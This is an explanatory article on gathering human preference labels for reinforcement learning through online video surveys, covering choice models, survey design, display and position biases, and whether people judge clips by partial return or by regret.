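# Collecting human preference labels for reinforcement learning through online surveys of behaviour videos

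## What is collected, and how does an online survey collect it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, operates in an environment such as a video game or a simulation of a robot. At each time step, it receives the state of the environment (for a simulated spacecraft, its position, speed and tilt) and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions based on the state. An *episode* is a single run with a beginning and an end, and a *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions in one episode. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every step. The *return* is the sum of those numbers over a trajectory or a short segment of one. The learning algorithm gradually changes the policy to increase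 the expected return.

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces an agent that collects plenty of reward without doing the task. Most people can recognise a scrambled egg, and demonstrations could pass on some of that knowledge, but people struggle to demonstrate movements for a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. A person also cannot reward the agent at every step, because training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

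Researchers avoid this problem by fitting a function, called a *reward model*, to a limited number of human judgements. The model then supplies the reward automatically. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person watches two video clips of the agent's behaviour and indicates which is better. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite experiments in which relative judgements were easier for people, and less variable, than absolute ones such as marks out of ten. Part of the reason is that anyone who gives marks has to keep a scale in mind, and the scale can drift during the session. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially in simulated robotics.

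The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons are also better for fitting a reward model. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a computer in place of the human judge. In the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from exact total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently better. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so a reward model needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

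Each answer becomes a *preference label*, which consists of a pair of trajectories and a *preference probability*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the first trajectory is better. A program can also produce *synthetic labels* by adding up a benchmark's hand-written reward, the *ground-truth reward*, for each trajectory and marking the one with the higher total as better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used synthetic labels for all its main experiments. These labels are free and contain no mistakes, so they are useful for testing an algorithm, but they can't be produced for a task that has no reward function yet.

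### Two models of preference

A preference label records a comparison, whereas an agent needs a reward at every step. The link between them is a statistical assumption about how people choose. Write $G_i$ for the return of trajectory $i$ under the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(G_i-G_j)\right)}$$

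so the log-odds of preferring $i$ equal the difference between the two returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Some versions divide the difference by a "temperature", and a higher temperature describes a less consistent judge.

Thurstone's model is older, from 1927, and starts from a different picture. A trajectory has no single fixed quality in a person's eyes. Its quality varies around a mean $\mu_i$ according to a normal distribution, and the person prefers whichever trajectory comes out higher on the occasion. This leads to

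$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $C_{ii}$ and $C_{jj}$ are the variances of the two qualities, and $C_{ij}$ is their covariance. In a common simplification, "Case V", the square root equals 1 for every pair and only the difference in means remains.

Suppose that three trajectories A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, a person prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.88. If Thurstone's scale is set so that A also beats B with probability 0.73, the gap between A and B is 0.62 standard deviations. The gap between A and C is twice as large, which gives a probability of 0.89, close to Bradley–Terry's 0.88. The models differ noticeably only when one trajectory is far better. When the returns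 differ by four, the probability that the person picks the worse trajectory is 1.8% under Bradley–Terry and 0.7% under Thurstone.

In practice researchers use these formulas in reverse: they have the answers and look for the rewards that best explain them. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum \left[\,y \log P(i \succ j) + (1-y)\log P(j \succ i)\,\right]$$

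over all preference labels, where $y$ is the preference probability in the label. The loss is small when the reward model assigns high probability to the choices that people actually made.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, used a different method to produce a reward model that a person could read. They converted each preference probability $y$ into a distance, $\Phi^{-1}(y)$, and used least squares to find one score per trajectory so that the differences between scores matched these distances as closely as possible. They then used a decision tree to divide the possible states and actions into box-shaped regions. Each region's reward was the average score of the trajectories that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. This method simplifies the problem by assuming that every time step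 contributes equally to a trajectory's score, which is sometimes false.

Bewley and Lecue first used the Bradley–Terry model, but it gave most trajectories scores close to zero and gave a few others scores several orders of magnitude larger, and one mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking. They switched to Thurstone's Case V, which spread the scores evenly and tolerated mistakes better. The follow-up by Bewley and colleagues returned to Bradley–Terry and found that the change made little difference to the result. The earlier problems probably came more from the scale used in fitting the scores than from the Bradley–Terry model. The two fitting algorithms in the earlier attempt normally return the exponential of a trajectory's score, which greatly stretches the top of the range, whereas the later paper fitted the scores themselves and standardised their spread.

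### Live collection and survey collection

Christiano and colleagues collected their comparisons while the agent was learning, with three processes running at the same time. In the first, the agent practised using the current reward model and produced new trajectories. The second cut segments from these trajectories and sent them in pairs to a person. The third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far and passed the update back to the agent. This is *live collection*, in which a person judges new behaviour soon after it appears.

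Most of the judges were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each clip one to two seconds long. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", and took three to five seconds per answer on average. The experiments used 700 human answers for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, or 30 minutes to five hours of human time per experiment. An author replaced the contractors for two of the robotics tasks because time was short.

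When labels are collected live, people have to work around the training schedule. The contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet, and if the server ran out of clips, they waited a minute and refreshed the page. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent at the start. The rate of questions was then supposed to fall steadily, to half its initial level after two million frames. The contractors worked at an uneven pace and followed this plan only roughly. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this unevenness left too many labels in narrow parts of the range of behaviour, and they traced the irregular progress of one simulated robot to a contractor who had not followed the usual schedule.

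Bewley and Lecue also ran a live experiment with a single participant, who was one of the authors. They limited it to two of their four tasks because the work was so laborious. *SPLC* (2026), which deals with robots that move through crowds, also describes questioning people continuously during training as laborious, and gives this as a reason for the interest in learning from data collected beforehand.

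In *survey collection*, researchers prepare a fixed set of clips, many people rate pairs of them whenever it suits them, and the researchers fit the reward model after all the answers are in. The participants need not be available at the same time, and no computer sits idle waiting for their answers. However, the researchers can't adapt the survey to what the agent learns later. If the agent discovers an odd way to earn reward that no clip contained, no participant will have judged it.

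When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the beginning of training, using synthetic labels, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. This result only partly applies to surveys. Questions asked at the beginning of training can only cover a beginner's clumsy behaviour, but a survey can draw clips from a complete training run and include skilled behaviour too, as Bewley and Lecue's 62-person survey did.

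Other collections of human preferences vary widely in size. *PAWS* (2026) collected 500 comparisons for each of two robot-arm tasks, from ten non-authors who each compared 50 pairs of videos per task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had each seen 40 to 50 pairs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had five volunteers. For *CLARIFY* (2025), the authors gave the labels themselves, 20 or 100 per training run. Bewley and Lecue's survey had the most participants of this group, although each did rather little.

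### The survey of 62 people

For each of four tasks, Bewley and Lecue first trained a "pilot" agent on the ground-truth reward and made videos of its episodes as it learned. The videos therefore ranged from an untrained agent's flailing to competent performance. All four tasks are simulations in which every episode lasts a fixed number of steps.

*Pendulum* is a classic control problem from OpenAI Gym, a public library of test environments. The agent applies a turning force to a rod on a pivot to swing it upright and hold it there. The ground-truth reward is a penalty that grows with the square of the angle from upright, and to a lesser degree with the speed of rotation and the force applied.

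*LunarLander*, from the same library, shows a small craft descending towards a landing pad on uneven ground. The agent controls a main engine and a side engine. The ground-truth reward is higher for steps that bring the craft closer to the pad, slow it down or straighten it, and includes a little extra for each leg that touches the ground. The final step adds a bonus of 100 for landing on the pad or a penalty of 100 for crashing or drifting out of bounds. The episode normally stops at that point, but Bewley and Lecue switched this off to keep all trajectories equally long.

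They built the other two tasks themselves. In *FoodLava*, a black dot moves around a square maze with two walls. It earns 1 for each step in a green "food" corner, loses 1 for each step in a red "lava" strip along one side, and gets nothing elsewhere. In *RoboCar*, a four-wheeled car has to reach a green goal and avoid four black obstacles. The car always starts in the same place and faces the same way, but the goal moves between episodes. The car loses reward for being far from the goal and for touching obstacles, and gains 1 for each step it is near the goal. Participants watched RoboCar from above.

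The participants did not know any of these formulas and had to judge from their own understanding of each task. This was deliberate, so that Bewley and Lecue could later check the human judgements against the hidden reward.

Participants entered their survey answers in Google Forms. The clips were in a separate web application because each participant was to receive a different random set of pairs. The application showed the two trajectories of a pair side by side as looping videos, with no time limit, so participants could rewatch any part before deciding.

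For each pair, the participant chose a whole number from 0 to 10. A 0 meant the strongest preference for the left clip, a 10 meant the strongest preference for the right clip, and a 5 meant no preference. A linear formula later converted the rating to a preference probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Every participant rated ten pairs per task, 40 in all.

Bewley and Lecue advertised the survey among research groups in computer science and engineering, and among personal and professional contacts with no expertise in the field. Their university had approved the design before any experiment with people began. In one week, 62 people responded. Each gave ten ratings per task, which produced 620 preference labels for each of the four tasks and 2,480 in total.

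The 620 labels cover only a small part of what participants could have compared, and the part shrinks quickly as the stock of clips grows. A stock of $n$ trajectories contains $n(n-1)/2$ different pairs:

| Task | Steps per episode | Pilot trajectories | Possible pairs | Share covered by 620 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 200 | 19,900 | 3.1% |
| LunarLander | 300 | 200 | 19,900 | 3.1% |
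| FoodLava | 200 | 400 | 79,800 | 0.8% |
| RoboCar | 200 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.1% |

The participants also answered questions about themselves and about the study. They chose one of five levels of expertise: none, some knowledge of AI, some knowledge of reinforcement learning, expert in AI, or expert in reinforcement learning. Before and after the rating, they estimated whether the method would succeed, choosing from options that ranged from "Definite Yes" to "Definite No" and included "It Depends" and "No Idea". They also ranked the four tasks by how hard it was to give feedback on them. The counts that Bewley and Lecue published for this question add up to 53 people, so nine participants seem to be missing. The ranking predicted which tasks agents would later learn well from the survey's labels (Pendulum and LunarLander) and which they would not.

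Bewley and Lecue's online survey drew its pairs of trajectories at random under a few simple rules, one of which ruled out repeats, and they fitted the reward model once, at the end. They had originally planned to update the model during collection, as in their experiments with synthetic labels on the same trajectories. In those experiments they refitted the model after every 60 labels and used it to choose the next pairs, favouring trajectories that looked promising or whose scores were still uncertain. Doing this behind a public web page, with answers coming in at all hours for a week, would have been much more complicated to build. Bewley and Lecue thought that periodic updates would probably have improved the result. The simpler method also makes the human labels look somewhat worse than they should beside the synthetic ones, whose pairs were better chosen.

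### What the organisers have to decide

The organisers of an online survey have to settle nearly everything before the first participant begins, because any later change to the clips, the wording or the scale leaves them with two sets of answers that they cannot simply pool. A live experiment is easier to correct while it is running. In the one run by Christiano and colleagues, contractors could message a member of the team when something went wrong, and new clips kept arriving.

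Choosing the clips is the hardest of these decisions, because respondents can only judge the behaviour they are shown. Bewley and Lecue used clips from a pilot agent that already had access to the ground-truth reward. Anyone who needs a survey lacks that reward, and so can't build such an agent. Bewley and Lecue concede that their arrangement was "somewhat contrived" and suggest using clips from agents that try out as many different behaviours as they can. The organisers also have to choose between whole episodes and short segments (the clips for *CLARIFY* lasted 1.5 seconds) and decide how much to explain about the task. The volunteers for *Residual Reward Models* received a description and a short practice round.

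Random pairs of videos are easy to serve and need no reward model, but some of the participants' effort goes into comparisons that provide little information. A rule against repeated pairs spreads the labels over as many pairs as possible, but it also means that no two participants judge the same pair, which makes it hard to find out whether they agree. Answer scales vary too. Bewley and Lecue used a scale from 0 to 10, *PAWS* made people choose one of the two videos and allowed no ties, and participants in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* could choose a video or answer "same" or "can't tell". Whatever the scale, the organisers need a rule that converts each answer into a preference probability.

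Sixty-two people labelling ten pairs each produce a dataset of similar size to ten people labelling 50 pairs each. With the smaller group, the organisers learn more about each person, while with the larger group, the data depend less on any individual's taste. Any check for random clicking has to be in the form from the start, as does a question about expertise if the organisers want to compare experts with beginners.

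Ethical review is also part of preparing a survey, and practice differs. Bewley and Lecue obtained full approval from their university. *PAWS* argues that its data collection was not human subjects research in the regulated sense, because participants were anonymous, gave no personal data and faced no risk from watching videos of a robot. That argument would be harder to make for a survey that asks people about their background or pays them through a crowdworking platform that records their identity.

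## What should participants see and be told?

Bewley and Lecue chose a side-by-side, looping display for psychological reasons. If a participant watches one clip and then the other, the first can act as an anchor, a reference point that distorts the judgement of the second. They showed both clips at once so that neither came first. They were also concerned about the peak-end rule, which says that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A participant who relies on memory might give little weight to a spacecraft's wobbling all the way down if it then landed neatly, whereas the reward model gives every step the same weight. Bewley and Lecue hoped that looping would reduce this effect by letting participants review the parts they had forgotten, but they tested neither choice against an alternative.

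Looping probably deals with only the "end" part of the peak-end rule. Participants can answer at any point in the loop, so the end of the episode is not necessarily the last thing they see, but a spectacular crash remains just as striking when repeated.

Video quality researchers have asked people to compare clips for much longer, showing them either one after the other or side by side. In *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices* (2018), viewers watch two versions of a clip in turn and pick the first or the second. *Perceptual quality comparison between single-layer and scalable videos* (2012) also showed clips consecutively, with a grey interval between them. *FVV Live* (2020) played them side by side and in sync on one television, following an international standard for such tests. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) looped the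 clips on two separate displays for as long as the viewer wanted. The unlimited time was meant to improve accuracy, but this is again a rationale rather than a finding.

These methods only partly carry over to agent behaviour. Two compressed versions of one scene match frame by frame, so a viewer can spot differences by glancing between them, but two trajectories usually diverge after a few steps, and the viewer has to follow both at once. There seems to be no controlled comparison of the two layouts using clips of agents.

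A survey can also show more than two clips at once. In *HEMVIP*, Jonell, Yoon and Wolfert (2021) had people rate several comparable videos in parallel, and the results agreed closely with those of earlier studies that used pairs. This could save time when there are many clips to judge, although it gives the participant even more to watch.

### Playback, camera and unequal clips

Studies differ in how much control they give the viewer. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a crowdsourced video-quality study, looped its clips and disabled all controls. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, gave people one button that started both videos and separate controls for each. Separate controls suit behaviour clips better, because participants can watch one trajectory properly before turning to the other. *LEHA-CVQAD* also loaded each pair completely before the task began, to prevent stutter. This is worth doing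 in robot surveys too, because stutter in a video looks very much like jerky robot movement.

Playback speed affects both what people see and how long they need. If each step is one frame, a 200-step episode lasts ten seconds at 20 frames per second and four seconds at 50. Bewley and Lecue based their plans on about ten labels per minute, or six seconds per pair. At that pace, a participant could watch a whole 200-step clip only at 33 frames per second or faster, and a whole 300-step clip only at 50 or faster. Both clips in a pair should at least play at the same speed, because participants often judge how fast or how smoothly an agent moves.

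The camera can hide the behaviour that participants are asked to judge. All 12 people in a preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues preferred to watch a robot arm from the front, but when the researchers later chose still images of particular events, they took some from other angles. A view from above, for example, best showed how close an object came to the edge of the table. In one task used by Christiano and colleagues, the pendulum could leave the screen. They told contractors to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one they couldn't see. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but the resulting labels record a limitation of the camera as a preference about behaviour.

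Clips of unequal length cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that a reward model adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. For two clips with $T_i$ and $T_j$ steps, the difference between their returns changes by

$$c\,(T_i-T_j)$$

which is zero if the clips are equally long. If one clip lasts 200 steps and the other ends after 50 because the robot fell, a constant of only 0.05 adds 7.5 to the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, that alone gives the longer clip a 99.9% chance of winning. The model could therefore explain the answers by rewarding the passage of time, without learning anything about how to hop or walk.

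Sometimes this is harmless, since a robot that stays up longer really is doing better. But participants can also infer the answer from a clip's length. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used clips of up to 200 steps for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the shorter clips were often those in which the robot had failed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in a driving study by pairing clips in which the car followed the same route for the same amount of time.

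### Does the side of the screen matter?

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, treat it as established that an item's position on the screen affects people's answers, citing work from 1969. A simple model of this bias adds a constant $b$ to the log-odds of choosing the left clip. With $b = 0.2$, people would choose the left one of two equally good clips 55% of the time. Bugakova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the effect of such irrelevant factors along with the items' scores. On real crowdsourced data, their model ranked items more accurately than earlier models.

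A badly designed form can produce a much larger bias. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) analysed 52,043 comparisons of image quality made online by 342 people. Its method flagged people who clicked on one side almost every time. In the example examined in detail, they all chose the left because the form had the left button selected by default and people in a hurry accepted it. No answer in a preference survey should be selected in advance, including the midpoint of a scale.

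Organisers who test their survey on an AI model should expect the position of the videos to affect its choices too. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) found that position changed an AI judge's choices by 17.7 percentage points, more than the 12.1 points due to content. This isn't evidence about people, but showing each pair in both orders works for both human and AI judges. *FVV Live* showed human viewers each of its 30 pairs twice, with the sides swapped. Swapping sides at random takes less of participants' time because nobody has to judge a pair twice.

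In the survey by Bewley and Lecue, the assignment of clips to the left and right may not have been quite random. Their sampling rule, read literally, required the left clip in each new pair to already have a rating, so after the opening pair every clip first appeared on the right. RoboCar had far more trajectories than labelled pairs, so many clips probably appeared only once, on the right. If participants tended to favour the left clip, those clips would have received slightly too low a score.

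### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues tried different clip lengths before settling on one to two seconds. A comparison of longer clips was much more useful for training the reward model than a comparison of shorter ones, but less useful per frame watched. In the robotics tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips.

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip for which this was true, since cutting it further would have removed information and saved the contractors little time. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked about whole trajectories, but used less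 than ten times as much human time.

Even so, short clips seem to have failed in Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. An agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the clips were too short for people to understand.

At the other extreme, Bewley and Lecue showed whole episodes of 200 or 300 steps. Participants then see how things turn out, such as whether the spacecraft lands, but a single answer doesn't show which of the hundreds of steps mattered. Kharyal and colleagues, who asked eight people to rate single clips, chose an intermediate length for Hopper. They judged 50 steps too short to assess the behaviour and set the limit at 200, because much longer clips make it harder to learn a reward. They did not base this choice on an experiment. For Reacher, a robot arm that moves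 towards a target, they kept 50 steps, which is a complete episode.

It makes sense to write the criterion first and then find the shortest clip in which a participant can apply it. The contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues judged Hopper mainly by whether its centre moved to the right, which is visible within a second or so. Participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues had to tell a robot that hopped once from one that hopped several times in a row, which is impossible if the clip ends after the first hop. The criterion matters more than the number of steps, which does not compare well between studies. The 1.5-second robotics clips used by Christiano and colleagues contained 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task.

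### Writing the instructions

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a general rule, to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and a short guide for each task. For Hopper, the first priority was movement to the right. If the two robots were roughly equal, the one with the higher centre won. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed was the tie-breaker.

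Some of the guidance was surprisingly precise. In Reacher, contractors were supposed to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance from its target throughout the clip over one that was close for part of it and far away for the rest. Suppose the first arm stays at distance 1, while the second spends half the clip at 0 and half at 2. The average distance is 1 for both, so a penalty proportional to distance would produce a tie. A penalty on squared distance averages 1 for the first arm and 2 for the second, which gives the intended preference. The instructions therefore gave contractors some information about the shape of the reward function without using any mathematics.

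For the Atari games, contractors first had to play for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. Their guide listed good and bad events and marked some as "very bad", such as being shot in BeamRider. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, contractors were to treat its play as average, but they were to treat a clip that showed the death as definitely bad.

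Contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clips, ignoring how the agent had got into its situation and whether it had more lives left than the agent in the other clip. Short segments need this rule because they start at different points in a game, and an agent would otherwise get credit for good play before the clip. Contractors were also told not to guess what would happen next, although people may find it hard not to.

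Kharyal and colleagues also gave participants a description of the task, guidance on good and bad behaviour, and a practice session that could last as long as they wanted. Participants could replay a clip any number of times and skip it if they were unsure. Practice is useful in an online survey because nobody is there to answer questions. Organisers can also add worked example answers to check that people have understood.

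Practice clips can also influence the answers. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a video of a self-driving car driving safely, another group a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers given with extreme confidence, so it is better evidence that the influence exists than of how large it usually is.

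Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling participants about the agent's known limitations and showing them a representative sample of its current behaviour. Leaving out the failures would be manipulation. In survey collection, the agent that will learn from the answers does not exist yet, so researchers cannot sample its behaviour. The nearest equivalent is to draw the practice clips at random from the same pool as the clips participants will label.

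### What to hide

Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black area in all seven Atari games, and also covered the number of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Their reward model worked from images of the screen, so it could in theory have based its predictions on the score alone. In a survey, a visible score would also let participants compare two numbers without watching the game. In a short clip, that score would mostly reflect play from before the clip began.

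The opposite problem arises when the ground-truth reward depends on something participants cannot see, because they are then judged against a standard they could not have applied. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the robot's joints). Videos do not show these directly, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties. Bewley and Lecue left a penalty of this kind in Pendulum, but its weight was only 0.001, so it can hardly have affected the comparison.

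In a real task where high forces wear out a robot's motors, the organisers can't drop the forces from the goal because participants overlook them. They can instead display the force next to the clip, tell participants which visible sign of it to look for, or add a hand-written penalty to the learned reward. Kharyal and colleagues came close to the second option in their guidance for Reacher, which described slow, controlled movements as better than fast, unstable ones.

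### When do instructions dictate the answer?

Detailed criteria make answers more uniform, but if they are too detailed, the survey no longer measures what people prefer. A useful test is whether a programmer could turn the instructions into code that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Hopper would take a few lines of code, which would compare how far the robot's centre moved to the right in each clip and, if the distances were roughly equal, compare the centres' heights. A contractor following these instructions is measuring the clips, more slowly and slightly less reliably than code would. That is acceptable in a benchmark, which tests whether the method can recover a known goal. For a new task, anyone who can write such instructions could probably write the reward function too.

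The instructions can determine whether the same clip counts as good or bad. In the ordinary version of the game Enduro, contractors were told to favour the agent that passed more cars. In another experiment with the same game, the goal was to stay level with the other cars, so passing them counted against the agent.

Instructions can also help human labels outperform the benchmark reward. In Ant, human labels led to significantly better results than synthetic ones, apparently because people had been asked to favour robots that stood upright. The ground-truth reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less helpful. The method succeeded here, but partly because of how the instruction was written.

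Telling participants too little can also make their labels inconsistent. The reward model that Bewley and Lecue fitted for RoboCar failed to penalise collisions with obstacles. They suspected this was because participants, who had only their own understanding of the task to go on, had not treated collisions consistently. A sentence on whether touching an obstacle matters might have prevented this, but the survey would then not have measured participants' own intuitions about collisions.

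Guidance does not remove all differences in how participants rate clips. Kharyal and colleagues ranked typical Hopper behaviour from an immediate fall to several hops in a row, but let participants choose their own rating scales. Across the two tasks, participants used between 4 and 12 levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar ground-truth returns.

Survey organisers should probably treat facts and priorities differently. Participants need to know what the agent is trying to do, what the objects on the screen are and how to treat a clip that starts after a crash. If the organisers already know that safety comes before speed, they should say so, but they should leave the question open if they want to find out how people weigh the two.

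### An interface that points out differences

Lyu and colleagues tried to use the display itself to help people. They first had 12 people, aged 19 to 28, each compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up a can and placing it in a bin. The participants then watched recordings of their sessions and explained their decisions.

Participants had three main difficulties. They struggled to form criteria before they knew what the robot could do. One man considered it serious if the arm knocked a can over, until he saw that it could pick up a fallen can. Participants also missed details, such as a light collision with the table, and got bored with the work, which one called "incredibly tedious".

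The resulting system, FARPLS, starts with pairs that cover very different kinds of behaviour, so that people see the range early. Buttons under the videos jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can, and replay them in a loop. For each trajectory, a chart shows the feature furthest from the average, for example an unusually long path. About every ten pairs, the system repeats an earlier one. It then shows a message praising people who give the same answer again, or suggesting a break to those who don't.

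In the evaluation, 21 people used FARPLS and another 21 used a plain page with two videos and a progress bar. Each person compared 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain page | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Ease of forming criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
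| Confidence in own answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. People who used FARPLS answered about one more in every ten repeated pairs consistently, but took 39% longer. In the time FARPLS users took, users of the plain page could have labelled about 40 more pairs. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on either set of answers, so it is unclear which set would have been more useful. They also did not separate the effects of the charts, the order of the pairs and the messages.

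Interviews with the 21 users of the plain page showed that 18 had not considered the robot's power use and 14 had not considered the force of contact, neither of which is visible in a video. Eight had missed the angle at which the gripper held the can, although it is visible. All 21 had noticed collisions. They were still fairly confident in their answers, and their estimates of how much they had overlooked were about the same as the FARPLS group's.

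Higher consistency does not prove that the labels are closer to what people want. A chart that singles out path length also suggests to participants that path length matters, and someone who follows the charts will be consistent without having formed a view. Overly detailed instructions cause the same problem, but with charts an algorithm picks the criterion, and it picks a new one for each pair. If participants base their answers on a displayed quantity such as contact force, the reward model also needs that quantity as an input. Otherwise, it will attribute the preference to whatever else differed between the two clips.

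## What do people judge when they compare two clips?

To infer rewards from people's answers, researchers have to assume that people compare clips by a particular quantity. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that this quantity was the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards during the clip. This would mean that people ignore what happened before the clip and what is likely to happen after it.

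People don't always seem to judge clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox and colleagues describe a task in which the agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps along the best route, and another shows two wasted steps. Both have a partial return of −2, so people who judged only by partial return would choose between them at random. Knox and colleagues suspected that most people would choose the agent that was moving toward the goal.

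### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

The alternatives to partial return also take the agent's prospects into account. The *value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it makes the best possible choice at every step. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and makes the best choices after that. For a clip of $T$ steps, with states $s_0$ to $s_T$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$, the formulas are

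$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

Regret adds up how far each decision fell short of the best one available, so it is zero for a clip with only the best decisions. Change in expected return measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end of the clip than at the start, counting the rewards received along the way. Either can replace the return in the Bradley–Terry formula, but regret needs a minus sign because lower regret is better.

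If the task is deterministic, the two alternatives are equivalent. In that case, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the values of all states between the first and last cancel in the sum for regret. This leaves $V^*(s_0) - \sum r_t - V^*(s_T)$, which is the change in expected return with its sign reversed.

When luck affects the outcome, judging by regret can lead to a different preference than judging by partial return or change in expected return. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. On average, a buyer loses 1, so buying has a regret of 1 whether or not the ticket wins. The change in expected return is +98 for a winner and −2 for a loser. Someone who judges by regret would prefer a clip of a person who doesn't buy a ticket to a clip of the winner, while someone who judges by either of the other two measures would prefer the clip of the winner.

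Knox and colleagues use two clips of a fast car near a brick wall to show how partial return can go wrong. In one clip, the car is about to crash badly into the wall, but the clip ends before the impact. In the other, the car starts in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. In the invented numbers below, a crash gives a reward of −100 and a scrape gives −5.

| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
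|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the last state | −100 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Change in expected return | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The escaping car starts at −5 because a scrape is the best possible outcome from there. Under Bradley–Terry with partial return, people would choose the doomed car 99.3% of the time. With either of the other quantities, they would almost always choose the escaping car.

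If the first clip ran for another second, it would include the crash, and partial return would also predict the sensible answer. The choice of quantity therefore matters most for short clips. All three quantities predict the same answers for two complete episodes that start in the same state, in a task without randomness.

### The delivery task

To find out which quantity people use, Knox and colleagues needed participants whose reward function they already knew. Otherwise, they could not have told whether a participant who chose the clip with the lower return was judging by regret or valued different things.

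They solved this problem by teaching the reward function to people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site. Participants judged a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Other moves gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. Coins stayed in place after the van drove over them, but they could at best cancel the road penalty, so circling a coin forever gained nothing.

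The instructions described all this in dollars and gave the aim as maximising the van's profit. Between instructions, participants drove the van themselves on small maps that each taught one or two rules, and they finished with two episodes on the survey map. They then compared pairs of short clips, most of them three moves long. After comprehension checks, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

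Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. This put the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes people recognise the best decisions.

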